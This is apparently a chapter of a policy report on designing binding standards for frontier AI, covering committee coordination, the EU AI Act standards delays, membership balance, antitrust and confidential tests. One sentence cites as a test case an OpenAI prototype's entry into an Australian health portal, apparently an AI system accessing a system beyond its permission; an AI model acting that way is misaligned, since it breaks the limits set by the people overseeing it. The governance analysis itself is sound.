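### A security clause in an evaluation standard

Suppose the evaluation committee drafts this clause for the few tests that can't run on a company's servers:

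> For a test that uses classified information, the developer shall send a complete copy of the model's weights to the government laboratory, which may keep the copy until it has finished its analysis.

The clause belongs in the evaluation standard because it is about how to run a test. But it also creates a second copy of the weights outside the developer's control, and the security committee handles weight protection.

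Under an endorsement rule, the evaluation committee would first check whether the security standard already covers the transfer. That standard requires two employees to approve it but doesn't cover how an outside laboratory should protect the copy. The evaluation committee would then have to send the clause to the security committee with a justification that explains why testers can't use the model on the developer's servers, how many models a year the clause would affect and how long the tests take.

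The security committee might accept the transfer but object to "until it has finished its analysis", because an analysis can go on for years. It could return the clause like this:

> For a test that uses classified information, the developer shall send a complete copy of the model's weights to the government laboratory. The laboratory shall protect the copy as the security standard requires for the model's capability level, and shall delete it within 30 days.

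If the tests take 45 days, the evaluation committee can say so and ask for 60. The two committees then use evidence to argue about how many days to allow, rather than arguing about whether security matters more than testing.

A regulator should make two changes to the Codex procedure. It should set a time limit, such as 14 days, after which an unanswered clause goes to the coordinating board. It should also keep a clause from becoming binding until somebody has endorsed it, though the draft can continue through the process in the meantime. These changes are needed because an endorsement for a food colouring can wait for the next session, while a bad AI security rule could let model weights leak, and they may never be recovered.

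The regulator should also restrict what the endorsing committee can object to. The security committee may object that 60 days is too long to keep a copy in a laboratory, but it should not be able to remove the test because it considers the test pointless. Otherwise, endorsement would give it a veto over the evaluation standard.

Endorsement doesn't help when both committees have a good claim to own the subject. A rule on how much access evaluators get, for example, concerns testing and security equally. The scope documents should name the owner of such a subject, and if they don't, the board has to.

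### The European AI standards

Europe's standards for the AI Act show what can happen when a regulator's timetable and a consensus process don't match. The standards cover high-risk AI systems, such as software for hiring or running critical infrastructure, not frontier models. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note since updated, the Commission had still not requested any standards for general-purpose models as of October 2026.

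The Commission made its request to CEN and CENELEC in May 2023 and set a deadline of April 2025. The work went to JTC 21, which the two bodies had established in 2021. One of its working groups handles strategy and the other four draft standards:

- Group 2 covers risk and quality management.
- Group 3 covers engineering subjects such as datasets and bias.
- Group 4 covers a framework for trustworthiness, which includes logging, accuracy and robustness.
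- Group 5 covers cybersecurity.

JTC 21 also has hundreds of experts from 35 countries, according to Smith's *Navigating the AI Act standards maze*, which calls its structure the largest and most inclusive that anyone in the standards community has seen.

The EU published the final AI Act in July 2024, only nine months before the drafters' deadline. ETUC reported in September 2024 that JTC 21 had adopted the project for a quality management standard, which left about seven months to write, consult on and approve it.

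JTC 21 missed the deadline. In June 2025 the European Commission replaced its request with one that, according to the new text, kept the same scope and technical content but allowed more time. Official accounts of the new deadline differ. The European Parliament gives August 2025, while slides by JTC 21's secretariat, in the Council of the European Union's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), give August 2026. JTC 21 had finished none of the harmonised standards by August 2025 and only one by August 2026.

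### The measures of October 2025

CEN and CENELEC's Technical Board, which oversees their whole programme of standards, stepped in that autumn. On 30 September it postponed any new JTC 21 project that the Commission hadn't asked for, according to the November issue of ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). Between 14 and 16 October it adopted what it called exceptional measures.

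Under the usual procedure, a working group agrees on a draft, which then goes to a public Enquiry, where national standards bodies collect comments and vote. The working group deals with the comments, and the national bodies then hold a Formal Vote on the final text.

The board asked JTC 21 to have a small group of experts, all already active in the committee, finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would receive these drafts only "for information and final comments" before the Enquiry. The board also allowed CEN and CENELEC to publish a standard without a Formal Vote if the Enquiry vote was positive. In that case, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, JTC 21 would deal with the comments in the next version.

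People leading the drafting objected at once. Bertuzzi (2025), in *European standard-setters to hand delayed AI standards to selected experts*, called the decision unprecedented and reported strong opposition from the specialists involved. The leaders of several projects then wrote to ask for the consensus process back, as MLex's *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process* (2025) reported. They said that using handpicked experts broke the bodies' internal rules and the core principles of standardisation.

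CEN and CENELEC replied that the measures were temporary, that the drafters came from inside the committee, and that the working groups and the public would still see every draft. They promised the standards by the last quarter of 2026. The law firm CMS wrote in *Speed vs Safety* (2025) that the bodies were relying on existing rules to shorten the procedure, so the claim that they broke those rules is at least disputed. JTC 21's chair and the leaders of the working groups and projects also drew up a plan for carrying out the decision. According to ETUC, the plan took the experts' concerns into account.

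Having a small group finish a draft can be sensible, provided the working group can still reject the result. Skipping the Formal Vote and leaving the comments for the next version is riskier when standards depend on one another. The Enquiry may be the first time an outsider reads two of the drafts together, and if that reader noticed that they define "harm" differently, the contradiction would still be published. A better rule would postpone ordinary improvements but require the committee to fix any contradiction before publication.

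The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, opened an inquiry into the wider process in summer 2025, so the October measures can't have prompted it. According to the Ombudsman, a complainant had sent the Commission a lawyer's paper arguing that standardisation must follow rule-of-law principles. The Ombudsman announced its request to the Commission on 27 November 2026 in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

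### What arrived, and when the law will apply

By late 2026 JTC 21 had delivered one harmonised standard for the AI Act, on quality management. It became fully usable on 14 October 2026, when the Commission cited it in the Official Journal (Digital Policy Alert, *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*). A provider that follows it is now presumed to comply with Article 17 of the Act (Arthur Cox, *Horizon Scanner*, 2026).

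The October measures contributed little to that standard. Its working group had agreed on the draft unanimously on 14 October 2025, the day the board's meeting began. CEN's catalogue shows a vote on formal approval closing on 11 June 2026, which suggests that the standard didn't skip the Formal Vote.

The six delayed drafts concern trustworthiness, datasets and bias, according to CMS, and none had become a published standard by October 2026. The December issue of ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported that work on trustworthiness was speeding up significantly and that the logging draft should reach the Enquiry on 23 January 2026, but the draft didn't get there until May. It might have taken even longer without the small group, so it's hard to say whether the measures saved any time.

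Most of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to start them only once standards and other support were available. Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates instead, in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. For uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, the duties will apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. For AI in products such as medical devices and lifts, they will apply from 2 August 2028.

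Fixed dates have an advantage over the Commission's proposal because companies with experts on the committee have a reason to keep arguing if a duty starts only when the standard is ready. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to plan on a further extension. But the standards may not be ready by a fixed date, and the EU had already moved its date once by the end of 2026.

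### Why the standards were late

Much of the delay had causes other than the use of several working groups. According to ETUC, the Commission told JTC 21's meeting in Copenhagen in November 2025 that the delays were largely due to a shortage of technical expertise. JTC 21's secretariat instead cited to national officials the complexity of first-of-their-kind standards, the time needed for consensus, and the many experts who had never drafted a standard before. Smith adds disputes over working methods, participation rules and governance. Each of these accounts comes from someone with a stake in the process, and the Commission had no reason to dwell on its own deadline, which it set before the law was final.

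The risk management draft is an example of delay within a single group. Working group 2 had to review more than 400 requests to reconsider parts of the text. In December 2025 it hoped to finish the draft that month, but the Enquiry began in May 2026, and German readers could still comment on CEN's draft until 11 November. The same group had agreed unanimously on the quality draft, so its trouble with the risk draft probably came more from the subject than from how JTC 21 divided the work.

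In cybersecurity, too, coordination with the other working groups didn't prevent a problem with the regulator. By November 2025, working group 5 had finished consulting the other groups on keeping their drafts consistent. The Commission then reviewed the draft and asked for a series of improvements, and the drafters had to rewrite much of it.

Coordination caused some of the work. JTC 21 expected inconsistencies, gaps and overlaps between its drafts, and by December 2025 it had set up a "technical coherence forum" to look for them. The forum's tasks included finding common terms and using worked examples to check how one standard leads to another. These tasks are useful, but JTC 21 started them eight months after the original deadline, when changing a definition could mean reopening text that a group had already agreed. Nobody seems to have measured how much time this added. On the available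 evidence, coordination seems to have caused less delay than scarce expertise and slow consensus, although it may explain many of the mismatches in the drafts.

A regulator for frontier AI should expect the same shortage of experts, perhaps a worse one, since the people who best understand the models mostly work for the companies that build them. A better timetable can keep experts from working on text that another committee is about to make obsolete, though it won't create more of them.

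### A sample timetable

The timetable below assumes three committees that start in January and must send complete drafts to the regulator by 1 September. It uses the dates in the sample scope document for the security committee. These dates are examples, and eight months would be very fast by European standards.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 15 January | The regulator approves the scope documents, and drafting begins with provisional terms |
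| 1 March | The evaluation committee sends draft capability levels to the others |
| 1 May | The security committee delivers its definitions of "escape" and "unauthorised access"; all shared terms and the number of capability levels freeze |
| 15 May | First exchange of complete drafts |
| 29 May | Last day to register a conflict found in the first exchange |
| 3 July | Last day for the board to decide those conflicts |
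| 10 July | Second exchange of complete drafts |
| 24 July | Last day to register a conflict found in the second exchange |
| 28 August | Last day for the board to decide those conflicts |
| 1 September | Complete drafts go to the regulator |

Shared terms freeze first because a late change to one can affect every clause that uses it. If "deployment" appears in 40 clauses across three drafts, changing its definition in August means rereading all 40 to check that they still work. A committee may discover that a definition is wrong, so changes should still be possible after 1 May, but the committee that wants one should have to list the clauses it would affect and get the coordinating board's approval.

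On each exchange date, every committee sends its current draft, even if parts are unfinished. Without this rule, a committee that is embarrassed by its draft will hold it back for another month, and the others will have to guess its contents while writing their own. At least two exchanges are needed, because fixing the conflicts found in the first may create new ones.

The escalation rule could read:

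> A committee that finds a conflict with another committee's draft shall enter it in a shared register, along with the wording it proposes. If the committees do not agree on wording within 14 days, their chairs shall meet. If the chairs do not agree within another 7 days, the coordinating board shall decide within 14 days and publish its reasons.

This takes at most 35 days, which is the time the timetable allows between 29 May and 3 July and between 24 July and 28 August. In the dispute over interim controls, for example, the evaluation committee would register the conflict on 29 May and propose seven days. Members who sit on both committees would have until 12 June to find a compromise, such as withdrawing people's access within seven days and changing the equipment within 30. If they failed, the chairs would have until 19 June to try. The board would then read both committees' wording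 and evidence and choose. It must settle the exact words and not just the principle, because the drafters have only four days to insert them after the second exchange.

The 14-day limit for endorsing a clause fits into the same rule, so a security clause in the evaluation standard would not need a separate timetable. A central drafting group of two or three editors could also check cross-references and terms in all three drafts between 28 August and 1 September, without power to change what a clause requires. If a committee collapses or misses both exchanges, the regulator might have to let such a group write the text. It should say so in the scope documents in January, so that nobody can accuse it of changing the rules halfway through.

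The board also needs to know what to do if one standard is late and the others are ready. Holding all three back is simplest, but then the slowest committee sets the date for every rule. The incident standard in the repaired example requires a report of any theft of weights, whatever the model's capability level, so it could take effect without the other two. The security standard can't fully work without capability levels, but its interim controls could apply to every frontier model until the levels are set.

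If even that isn't possible, the regulator should be able to issue a short temporary rule. The AI Act gives the Commission a similar power to adopt "common specifications" where standards are missing. That power was little help in 2026 because the specifications were late, according to the preamble to the European Union's amending law. A regulator should therefore write its temporary rule before the committees miss their deadline.

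## Choosing members and taking outside comment

Most people who understand frontier models work for the companies that build them, so a regulator can't simply keep those companies off its committees. Their engineers know how long it takes to retrain a copy of a model so that it stops refusing dangerous requests, and which security controls would halt a training run. Without that knowledge, a committee could write a test that nobody can run.

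But the engineers' employers stand to gain or lose money from the standards. A developer could argue for a weak rule, such as a level 3 threshold just above its newest model's score. The largest developers could also argue for an expensive rule, because a control that costs $20 million a year hardly matters to them but could keep a new rival out of the market.

Letting anyone join and vote does not by itself stop an industry from packing a vote. The National Fire Protection Association, whose electrical code many American states and cities adopt as law, had open membership in 1980, when it was considering whether to approve plastic pipes for wiring. Steel producers recruited 230 people to join and vote against the proposal at the annual meeting, and it lost by 394 votes to 390. The association's board found that the producers had got round its rules without breaking them. In *Allied Tube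 v. Indian Head* (1988), the US Supreme Court held that the largest producer had no immunity from antitrust law for packing the meeting.

### The usual safeguards

A standards organisation can limit how many votes any one interest group holds. Suppose a committee has 20 members and a draft needs two-thirds of their votes, which means 14. Seven developers voting together could block any draft. A limit of one-third would allow at most six developers, who would still have substantial influence but could not block a draft that every other member supported.

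The limit works only if members are honest about which interest they represent. A consultant may call herself independent while a developer pays most of her fees, and a cloud company may sit as a "user" of AI while owning part of a developer. Members should disclose their employers, main clients, funding and investments, and report any changes.

People outside the committee need safeguards too. The committee should publish its draft, let anyone comment, and answer each objection in writing, with reasons. Written replies make awkward objections harder to ignore and give the regulator a record. Anyone who thinks the committee broke its own rules should be able to appeal to people who took no part in the decision. Appeals should mostly concern procedure, such as whether a member hid a conflict of interest, because a panel that could reopen every technical choice would become a second standards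 committee with less expertise.

### American and European rules

The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) accredits organisations that write standards and requires them to follow its *Essential Requirements*. In Europe, Regulation 1025/2012 sets the legal framework, and CEN and CENELEC add their own rules. The European column below draws on the European Commission's account of the regulation and these rules.

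| | ANSI *Essential Requirements* | Regulation 1025/2012 with CEN and CENELEC's rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who votes | Committee members, grouped by interest | National standards bodies |
| Limit on one interest | Normally a third of the members for safety standards | No number, but the European bodies must report on participation by small firms and societal groups |
| Outside comment | Anyone may comment, and objectors must receive a written answer with reasons | Anyone may comment during the public Enquiry |
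| Appeals | To the organisation that wrote the standard, then to ANSI | Member states and the European Parliament may formally object to a standard |
| Money for outsiders | None required | EU grants to organisations for small firms, consumers, the environment and workers |

The American rules balance interests inside each committee, while the European rules balance countries and leave much of the balancing of interests to national bodies. A firm with offices in ten countries may therefore be able to influence ten national positions. The duty to include other groups also depends on reporting, and CEN gathers much of the data for its annual report by surveying those same national bodies online.

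But a right to a seat does little for a consumer group that can't afford to send anyone. For binding AI standards, a regulator could combine ANSI's one-third limit and written answers with the EU's grants.

### The cost of three committees

Suppose three committees each meet for one day a month, and a member spends 30 hours a month on each: 8 in the meeting, 16 reading drafts and writing comments, and 6 in calls with smaller groups. That comes to 240 hours per committee over the eight months of the sample timetable. A member who sits on all three would spend 720 hours.

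A small charity has two AI specialists, who each work 140 hours a month and can spend a quarter of their time on standards. Over eight months, they have 2 × 140 × 8 × ¼ = 560 hours. Each committee takes 240 hours, so they can sit on two and have only 80 hours left for the third. A developer with 50 such specialists has 56,000 working hours in the same period, and all three committees take about 1.3% of them.

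The developer can also send a different specialist to each committee, with all of them agreeing on one position beforehand. One specialist might ask the evaluation committee for 30 days to check a test result before a model's level changes, while another asks the security committee for 30 days after the change to install controls. Each committee may find the request it hears reasonable, but granting both would leave a dangerous model without extra protection for 60 days.

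Limiting votes in each committee doesn't prevent this, because the developer needs only one member in each. If only large firms can afford to have someone sit on two committees, each committee will also hear about the others' work from those firms. The regulator should publish a single list of all the committees' members and make sure that some of the shared members come from outside those firms.

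The table compares three ways to help the charity.

| Remedy | Hours the charity needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Paid places on all three committees | 720, including 160 beyond what it can spare | Members may hesitate to criticise whoever pays them |
| Pooled representatives | 288 | Groups with different aims have to trust one another |
| One joint consultation on all three drafts | 80 | The committees have already made many of their choices |

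With pooled representatives, three charities each cover one committee for 240 hours and spend 6 hours a month briefing one another, which adds 48 hours. The joint consultation figure allows 20 hours to read each draft and 20 to write comments. In the sample timetable, the consultation could run from 15 May, when the committees exchange complete drafts, to 12 June. The committees would then have four weeks to deal with the comments before the second exchange.

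Publishing the drafts together matters because outsiders must compare them to find contradictions. Europe's draft on quality management went out for comment seven months before the draft on risk management, so its readers had no public risk draft to check it against.

Some comments will also concern two standards. If the charity objects to the 60 days, the evaluation committee can reply that controls are a security matter, and the security committee can reply that checking results is an evaluation matter. The coordinating board should answer such comments itself, and one appeals panel should serve all the committees.

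The EU already combines payment with pooling. According to the European Commission, its annual grants for all standards work, not only AI, average €1.65 million for Small Business Standards, €1.37 million for the consumer group ANEC, €833,000 for the environmental group ECOS and €366,000 for ETUC, the trade union confederation. ANEC has experts in every JTC 21 working group, while ECOS seems only to monitor the AI work. ETUC receives the smallest grant but leads JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness, so funding alone doesn't explain how involved each group is. A Commission evaluation found that EU funding mostly covers these organisations' reporting and operating costs, but that the length of the process, the cost of taking part and a lack of skills still hold them back.

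For three AI committees, pooled representatives and a joint consultation would probably give small organisations the most influence for their time. The regulator should pay the representatives, let the organisations choose them, and guarantee the funding for the whole project so that nobody can withdraw it after an unwelcome comment.

### Who sits on JTC 21

More than 300 experts from 24 countries attended JTC 21's plenary in Stavanger in May 2025, according to CADE's *European experts convene in Stavanger to harmonise AI standards*. Over 1,000 more specialists worked in national mirror committees, the groups that form each country's position on European drafts. Smith puts the number of countries at 35, so the two counts probably used different dates or methods.

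The number of these people who represent industry is disputed. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, says a few large technology companies dominate the work. The European Commission has no official statistics, but it cites a questionnaire that JTC 21's inclusiveness group launched in March 2025. According to the results, civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents make up more than half of the experts.

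That result is weak evidence. The Commission gave neither the exact shares nor the number of respondents, and the full results are on a platform that requires a login. The members classified themselves, and "independents" could include consultants with industry clients. A headcount also doesn't show who does the drafting, because an expert who writes half of a standard counts the same as one who attends one meeting a year. A few people may be given much of the drafting. In October 2025, for example, CEN and CENELEC's board asked for a small group to finish six delayed drafts.

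Excluding industry would create a different problem, as critics of the EU's Code of Practice argued when developers made up only a small share of its participants. The Commission also points out that private firms are the main users of harmonised standards and have much of the technical knowledge. A regulator could publish each member's employer and funding, who attended meetings, and who wrote each clause, so that outsiders could judge industry's influence.

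### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho. It wanted the Commission to publish the affiliations of JTC 21's experts, make consultants name their clients, release minutes and working documents, and improve the balance of interests. Anjinho opened an inquiry on 26 September 2025 with a letter to the Commission's president titled *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*.

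Anjinho's letter relied on two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice. In 2016 the court required the Commission to monitor the standards bodies' work in detail. In 2024 it ruled that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that the public interest requires their disclosure. Anjinho found these rulings hard to reconcile with the Commission's earlier statement that it wasn't responsible for the standards bodies' work or how they did it.

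In February 2026 the European Commission accepted that it had a central role in overseeing the process but rejected most of the complainant's requests. It argued that the 2024 ruling doesn't cover drafts or minutes, because a draft has no legal effect until the Commission cites it. It also argued that releasing them would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests, and said it didn't hold the agendas, the minutes or a list of affiliations. Several of its officials can log in to the platform where CEN and CENELEC keep their documents, but the platform shows only which national body appointed each expert.

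The Commission also opposed extending the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups to standards groups. Expert group members must declare that they have no conflict, which would exclude anyone who works for an AI provider. This is a good argument against excluding people with conflicts, but not against requiring them to disclose those conflicts. The Commission's only comment on publishing the composition of standards groups was that someone would have to assess the effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model.

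CEN and CENELEC replied that their rules keep working documents within the bodies cooperating in the work. Their code of conduct also bars members from revealing other participants' identity or affiliation without consent. They argued that they had done more than usual to inform the public about the AI standards, citing a website, a LinkedIn group, a newsletter with about 500 subscribers and the public Enquiry.

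Anjinho wrote again on 30 April 2026, in the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. She said the Commission had clarified several points but important questions about transparency remained. The court had not decided whether the public interest might also require disclosure of minutes and lists of participants, and she asked what legal means the Commission had to demand more openness. The Ombudsman then requested more transparency on 27 November.

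According to Gândul's *UE vrea să taie 300 milioane de euro pe an*, a separate Commission proposal would widen participation by small firms, researchers, civil society and public authorities, and make about 3,650 harmonised standards free to read. Parliament and the member states still have to consider it. Free access would help people who must follow a standard, but it wouldn't reveal who wrote it.

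An AI regulator can avoid much of this dispute by making disclosure of affiliations a condition of membership from the first day. Publishing affiliations is harder after members have joined under rules that kept them private.

### California's working groups

SB 813, which California's governor signed on 9 September 2026, sets up a voluntary scheme for independent verification organisations, which are auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. The state's Government Operations Agency must set criteria for these organisations by January 2028. It must also convene working groups to gather views on those criteria and on which standards to use, and must report the groups' findings to the legislature. The groups must include engineers from competing AI companies and AI safety experts, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026).

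Developers don't have to hire one of these auditors. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit under an identified standard is relevant evidence but doesn't decide the case. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office calls the scheme voluntary and flexible in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

Earlier versions of the bill went further. According to the drafts collected in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the first would have given developers of certified models a defence against lawsuits for injury or damage. By June 2026 the bill instead provided for a seven-member state commission that would write standards itself. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), two seats would have gone to AI businesses, one large and one small. The other five were for an academic, representatives of civil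 society and workers (one each), the head of the state's accountancy board and the Attorney General. Business would have had 29% of the seats, just under the American one-third limit. Legislators removed the commission and the state-written standards on 24 August. The software trade group BSA welcomed the change but still had significant concerns about the bill.

The final law guarantees developers and safety experts a place but sets no voting rule, no limit on either group and no duty to answer comments. That may be enough for groups that only advise, but a committee whose text will bind firms needs all three. Auditors may accept market-rate payment from a company they assess, but the payment can't depend on the result. The same rule would suit consultants on a standards committee.

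### When rivals write rules together

Antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree on prices, output or who serves which customers. Engineers from rival laboratories who meet to discuss safety could easily end up discussing these subjects too. If one says that her company will delay a model until April for extra tests, and the others decide to wait too, they may have restricted competition even if safety was their only motive.

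Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants to make some of this legal. In September 2026 he called for a slower pace of AI development and said that the government would need to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". The laboratories argue that a company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals, so each may be willing to slow down only if the others do. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes the companies as asking Congress and regulators for a broad exemption, so accounts differ on how much the companies want.

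Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American antitrust law, objected on 15 September. He said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He was giving his personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic. He argued that regulation protects established firms by creating barriers to entry, and that an exemption would make the problem worse. Mondaq reports that he warned of "moat digging".

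OpenAI's top lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said that his company, Anthropic and Google needed no antitrust waiver to talk about safety. Antitrust experts made a similar point in The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, noting that the authorities had already said companies may share cybersecurity information. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller developer Cohere, objected to a few companies writing the rules under a waiver and has accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel". His concern extends to industry-funded bodies. According to The Straits Times, Hassabis expected industry to provide most of the funding for his proposed standards body.

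A regulator's committees can probably do most of their work without a waiver. Writing a public test that applies to every developer is very different from agreeing privately when to release models. An American law of 2004 also reduces the antitrust risk for standards organisations with open and balanced procedures, though it doesn't protect the firms that take part. Committees should still follow a few rules:

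- The regulator sends out the agenda in advance, and one of its officials attends every meeting, including calls between subgroups.
- Members don't discuss prices, customers, release dates or plans for buying computing power.
- If a committee needs commercially sensitive figures, such as the cost of a security control, each firm sends them to the regulator, which gives the committee a range.
- If safety requires a delay or pause, the regulator orders it under its own legal powers.

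These rules deal with collusion, but Ferguson's worry about barriers to entry applies to standards that firms write legally. Each committee should therefore estimate what its draft would cost a small developer and explain why a cheaper rule wouldn't work.

### Secret test results and security details

Like unrepaired security flaws, some test questions have to stay secret. A list of questions that tests whether a model can help someone make a virus could itself help someone make one. But committees could use such cases to justify closing whole meetings, which would leave developers and officials to write the standards by themselves.

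The binding text should always be public, because firms can't follow rules they haven't read, and the public can't judge rules it hasn't read. The evaluation standard could state the number of tasks in the virus test, the time limit, the tools the model may use and the pass mark, while the regulator keeps the questions secret. A university researcher who hasn't seen the questions could then still object that two hours is too short.

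A small panel should check the test questions themselves, and at least two of its members should have no ties to a developer. Developers' staff have a weaker claim to see the questions than vetted outsiders, because a company that has the questions could train its next model on them, even by accident, and make the test useless. Panel members may need security clearances, which can take months. The regulator should pay for the clearances and start the process early, or only people who already have them will be able to serve.

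A regulator could base committee members' duty of secrecy on a proposal that Anthropic made for independent evaluators. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the evaluators would have to agree not to copy, keep or disclose confidential information, but could otherwise publish what they liked, including criticism of the developer. Under a similar rule, a member of a standards committee could say publicly that a security requirement was too weak without revealing which company's defences had failed.

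Removing a company's name from a failed test result may not conceal which company it was, because there are so few frontier developers that committee members could guess. The few members allowed to read full incident reports could handle these results the same way.

SB 813 requires an auditor that removes information from a report to describe the kind of information removed and justify the removal, as far as secrecy allows, and to keep the full version for five years. The same rule would suit the committees' written replies and public minutes. The regulator, not the company concerned, should decide whether a committee's redaction is justified. An outsider who doubts the decision should be able to ask the appeals panel to read the full version.

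## The regulator's check before standards bind

In the sample timetable, the three committees send complete drafts to the regulator on 1 September, after exchanging drafts twice. The regulator should still make its own check before signing them. Everyone who compared the drafts also helped to write one of them, and the regulator will have to defend all three when a firm challenges a penalty.

### Five steps in order

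The cheapest steps come first, so that the regulator can return a hopeless draft before asking the public to read it.

| Step | Question | Sample dates |
|---|---|---|
| Each text against the statute | Does every legal requirement have a clause, and every clause a legal basis? | 1–14 September |
| The texts against one another | Can a firm obey all of them at once? | 15–30 September |
| Trial on past and invented cases | Do different readers reach the same sensible answer? | October |
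| Public consultation on the whole set | What have the committees and the regulator missed? | November |
| Decision with reasons | Which texts should bind, and from when? | By 15 January |

For the first step, officials can take the annex that matched each legal requirement to a committee and add the numbers of the clauses that meet each one. A clause that matches no requirement may go beyond the law. If the statute covers only theft and tampering, for example, a court might strike down a clause that requires developers to keep their weights in the country.

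The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a private body that drafts binding standards for the power grid, keeps similar records. Its *Standards Development Mapping of FERC Order 901 Directives and Other Guidance* (2024) lists the paragraphs of a regulator's order beside the drafting projects that address them, and calls for teams to coordinate any overlaps. In NERC's *Consideration of Directives from FERC Order 901* (2024), one drafting team answers the regulator's instructions one at a time.

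In the second step, officials look for conflicting definitions, thresholds and deadlines, as well as duplicate duties, gaps and circular references. They also follow every entry in the register of hand-offs from one text to the other. At least one of these officials should be new to the project, because those who attended the committees' meetings know what each clause was supposed to mean and may read that meaning into words that don't contain it.

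For the trial, which comes next, officials write up perhaps twenty cases and ask several inspectors, working separately, what the developer must do in each and by when. The cases should include the theft of weights on day 20 and the OpenAI prototype's entry into the Australian health portal. A few should require no action, because a standard also fails if it treats every glitch as an emergency.

Inspectors can all agree on the wrong result. Under the original rules on stolen weights, they would all have agreed that the developer had nothing to report. So someone has to write down beforehand what result the statute's purpose calls for in each case. People outside the committees should write the cases, since drafters tend to think of situations they have already provided for. The regulator should also hold back ten cases until the committees have fixed the faults that the first ten exposed.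 Otherwise the committees could fix the text for only those first ten cases and leave faults elsewhere.

The evaluation standard also needs a practical trial. Two evaluators can test the same model under the draft without seeing each other's results. If one puts it at level 2 and the other at level 3, the method leaves them too much choice.

The public then sees the full set of standards, with the register and the trial results. The committees' own consultation in May and June covered unfinished drafts, but readers can now judge what the three standards would cost a firm together. Finally, the regulator decides on each standard and publishes its reasons, including its answers to the main objections. A committee that gets its draft back needs those reasons to revise it, and a court will use them to judge whether the regulator reached its own conclusions.

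### Approving, restricting, remanding or rewriting

Suppose the evaluation draft lets each evaluator decide how long a model gets for a hacking task. In the trial, one evaluator gave the model two hours and rated it level 2, and the other gave it two days and rated it level 3. The regulator has four options.

| Decision | Effect | Suits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval, perhaps with an order to improve the text later | The whole draft binds | A small flaw in an urgent standard | "Later" becomes years |
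| Approval with restrictions | The draft binds except for the faulty part | A flaw that officials can cut out cleanly | The cut leaves a hole, perhaps in another standard |
| Remand | Nothing binds yet, and the committee gets reasons and a deadline | A serious flaw that takes expertise to repair | The committee sends back much the same text |
| Rewriting | The regulator's own wording binds | A committee that has failed twice, or an immediate danger | Officials get a technical detail wrong, and volunteers leave |

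Here the regulator should probably remand the standard to the committee. Approval would let developers shop for the evaluator with the shortest test. Striking out the clause would leave the standard with no time limit, and evaluators would go on choosing their own. Officials could set a two-day limit themselves, but the committee is more likely to know whether models stop improving after ten hours or keep improving for a week.

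When the regulator remands a standard, it should describe the problem and set a deadline, but leave the wording to the committee. It also has to check which other standards rely on the returned text. If it returns the evaluation standard, for example, the security standard has no capability levels to refer to.

### How the EU accepted radio standards with restrictions

When a European standards body delivers a harmonised standard, the Commission checks the standard against its original request. The European Commission (2025) recorded doing this with ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, in a decision on radio equipment. According to the decision, the radio equipment directive presumes that equipment complies if it meets harmonised standards "or parts thereof", so the Commission can accept part of a standard.

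*Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/138*, dated 28 January 2025, cited EN 18031, a series of three cybersecurity standards for radio equipment such as phones and connected toys. The parts support separate legal requirements on protecting networks, protecting personal data and preventing fraud. The European Commission's *Guidance on the Application of the Harmonised Standards Series EN 18031:2024* confirms that the Commission accepted all three "with some restrictions" and that the legal requirements would apply from 1 August 2025.

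One restriction concerns software updates. According to *Understanding EU Commission Implementation of Decision (EU) 2025/138*, by the wireless module maker Ezurio, meeting the assessment criteria in one clause of the third part gives no presumption of compliance with the fraud requirement. A maker of payment terminals could meet those criteria and still have to show by other means that its updates protect customers.

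The restrictions can change who checks the product. A manufacturer that fully follows the standards and stays within the restrictions may declare its own compliance, according to *The European Commission has incorporated EN 18031 into the harmonized standard*, by the Chinese research institute CAICT. Otherwise it needs a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that examines products under EU law.

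Accepting most of the series gave manufacturers usable standards six months before the requirements applied. Refusing the whole series over a few clauses might have sent far more manufacturers to notified bodies, which have limited staff.

An AI regulator can copy this only if its statute contains a general duty separate from the standards. When the Commission denies the presumption to a clause on updates, the law against fraud-prone equipment still applies. But if a binding security standard is the only rule on protecting weights, cutting a weak clause from it leaves developers with no duty on that point. The statute should include a short general duty that applies wherever the regulator has restricted a standard, such as a duty to protect weights in proportion to the harm their theft could cause.

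### Section 215 and the American grid

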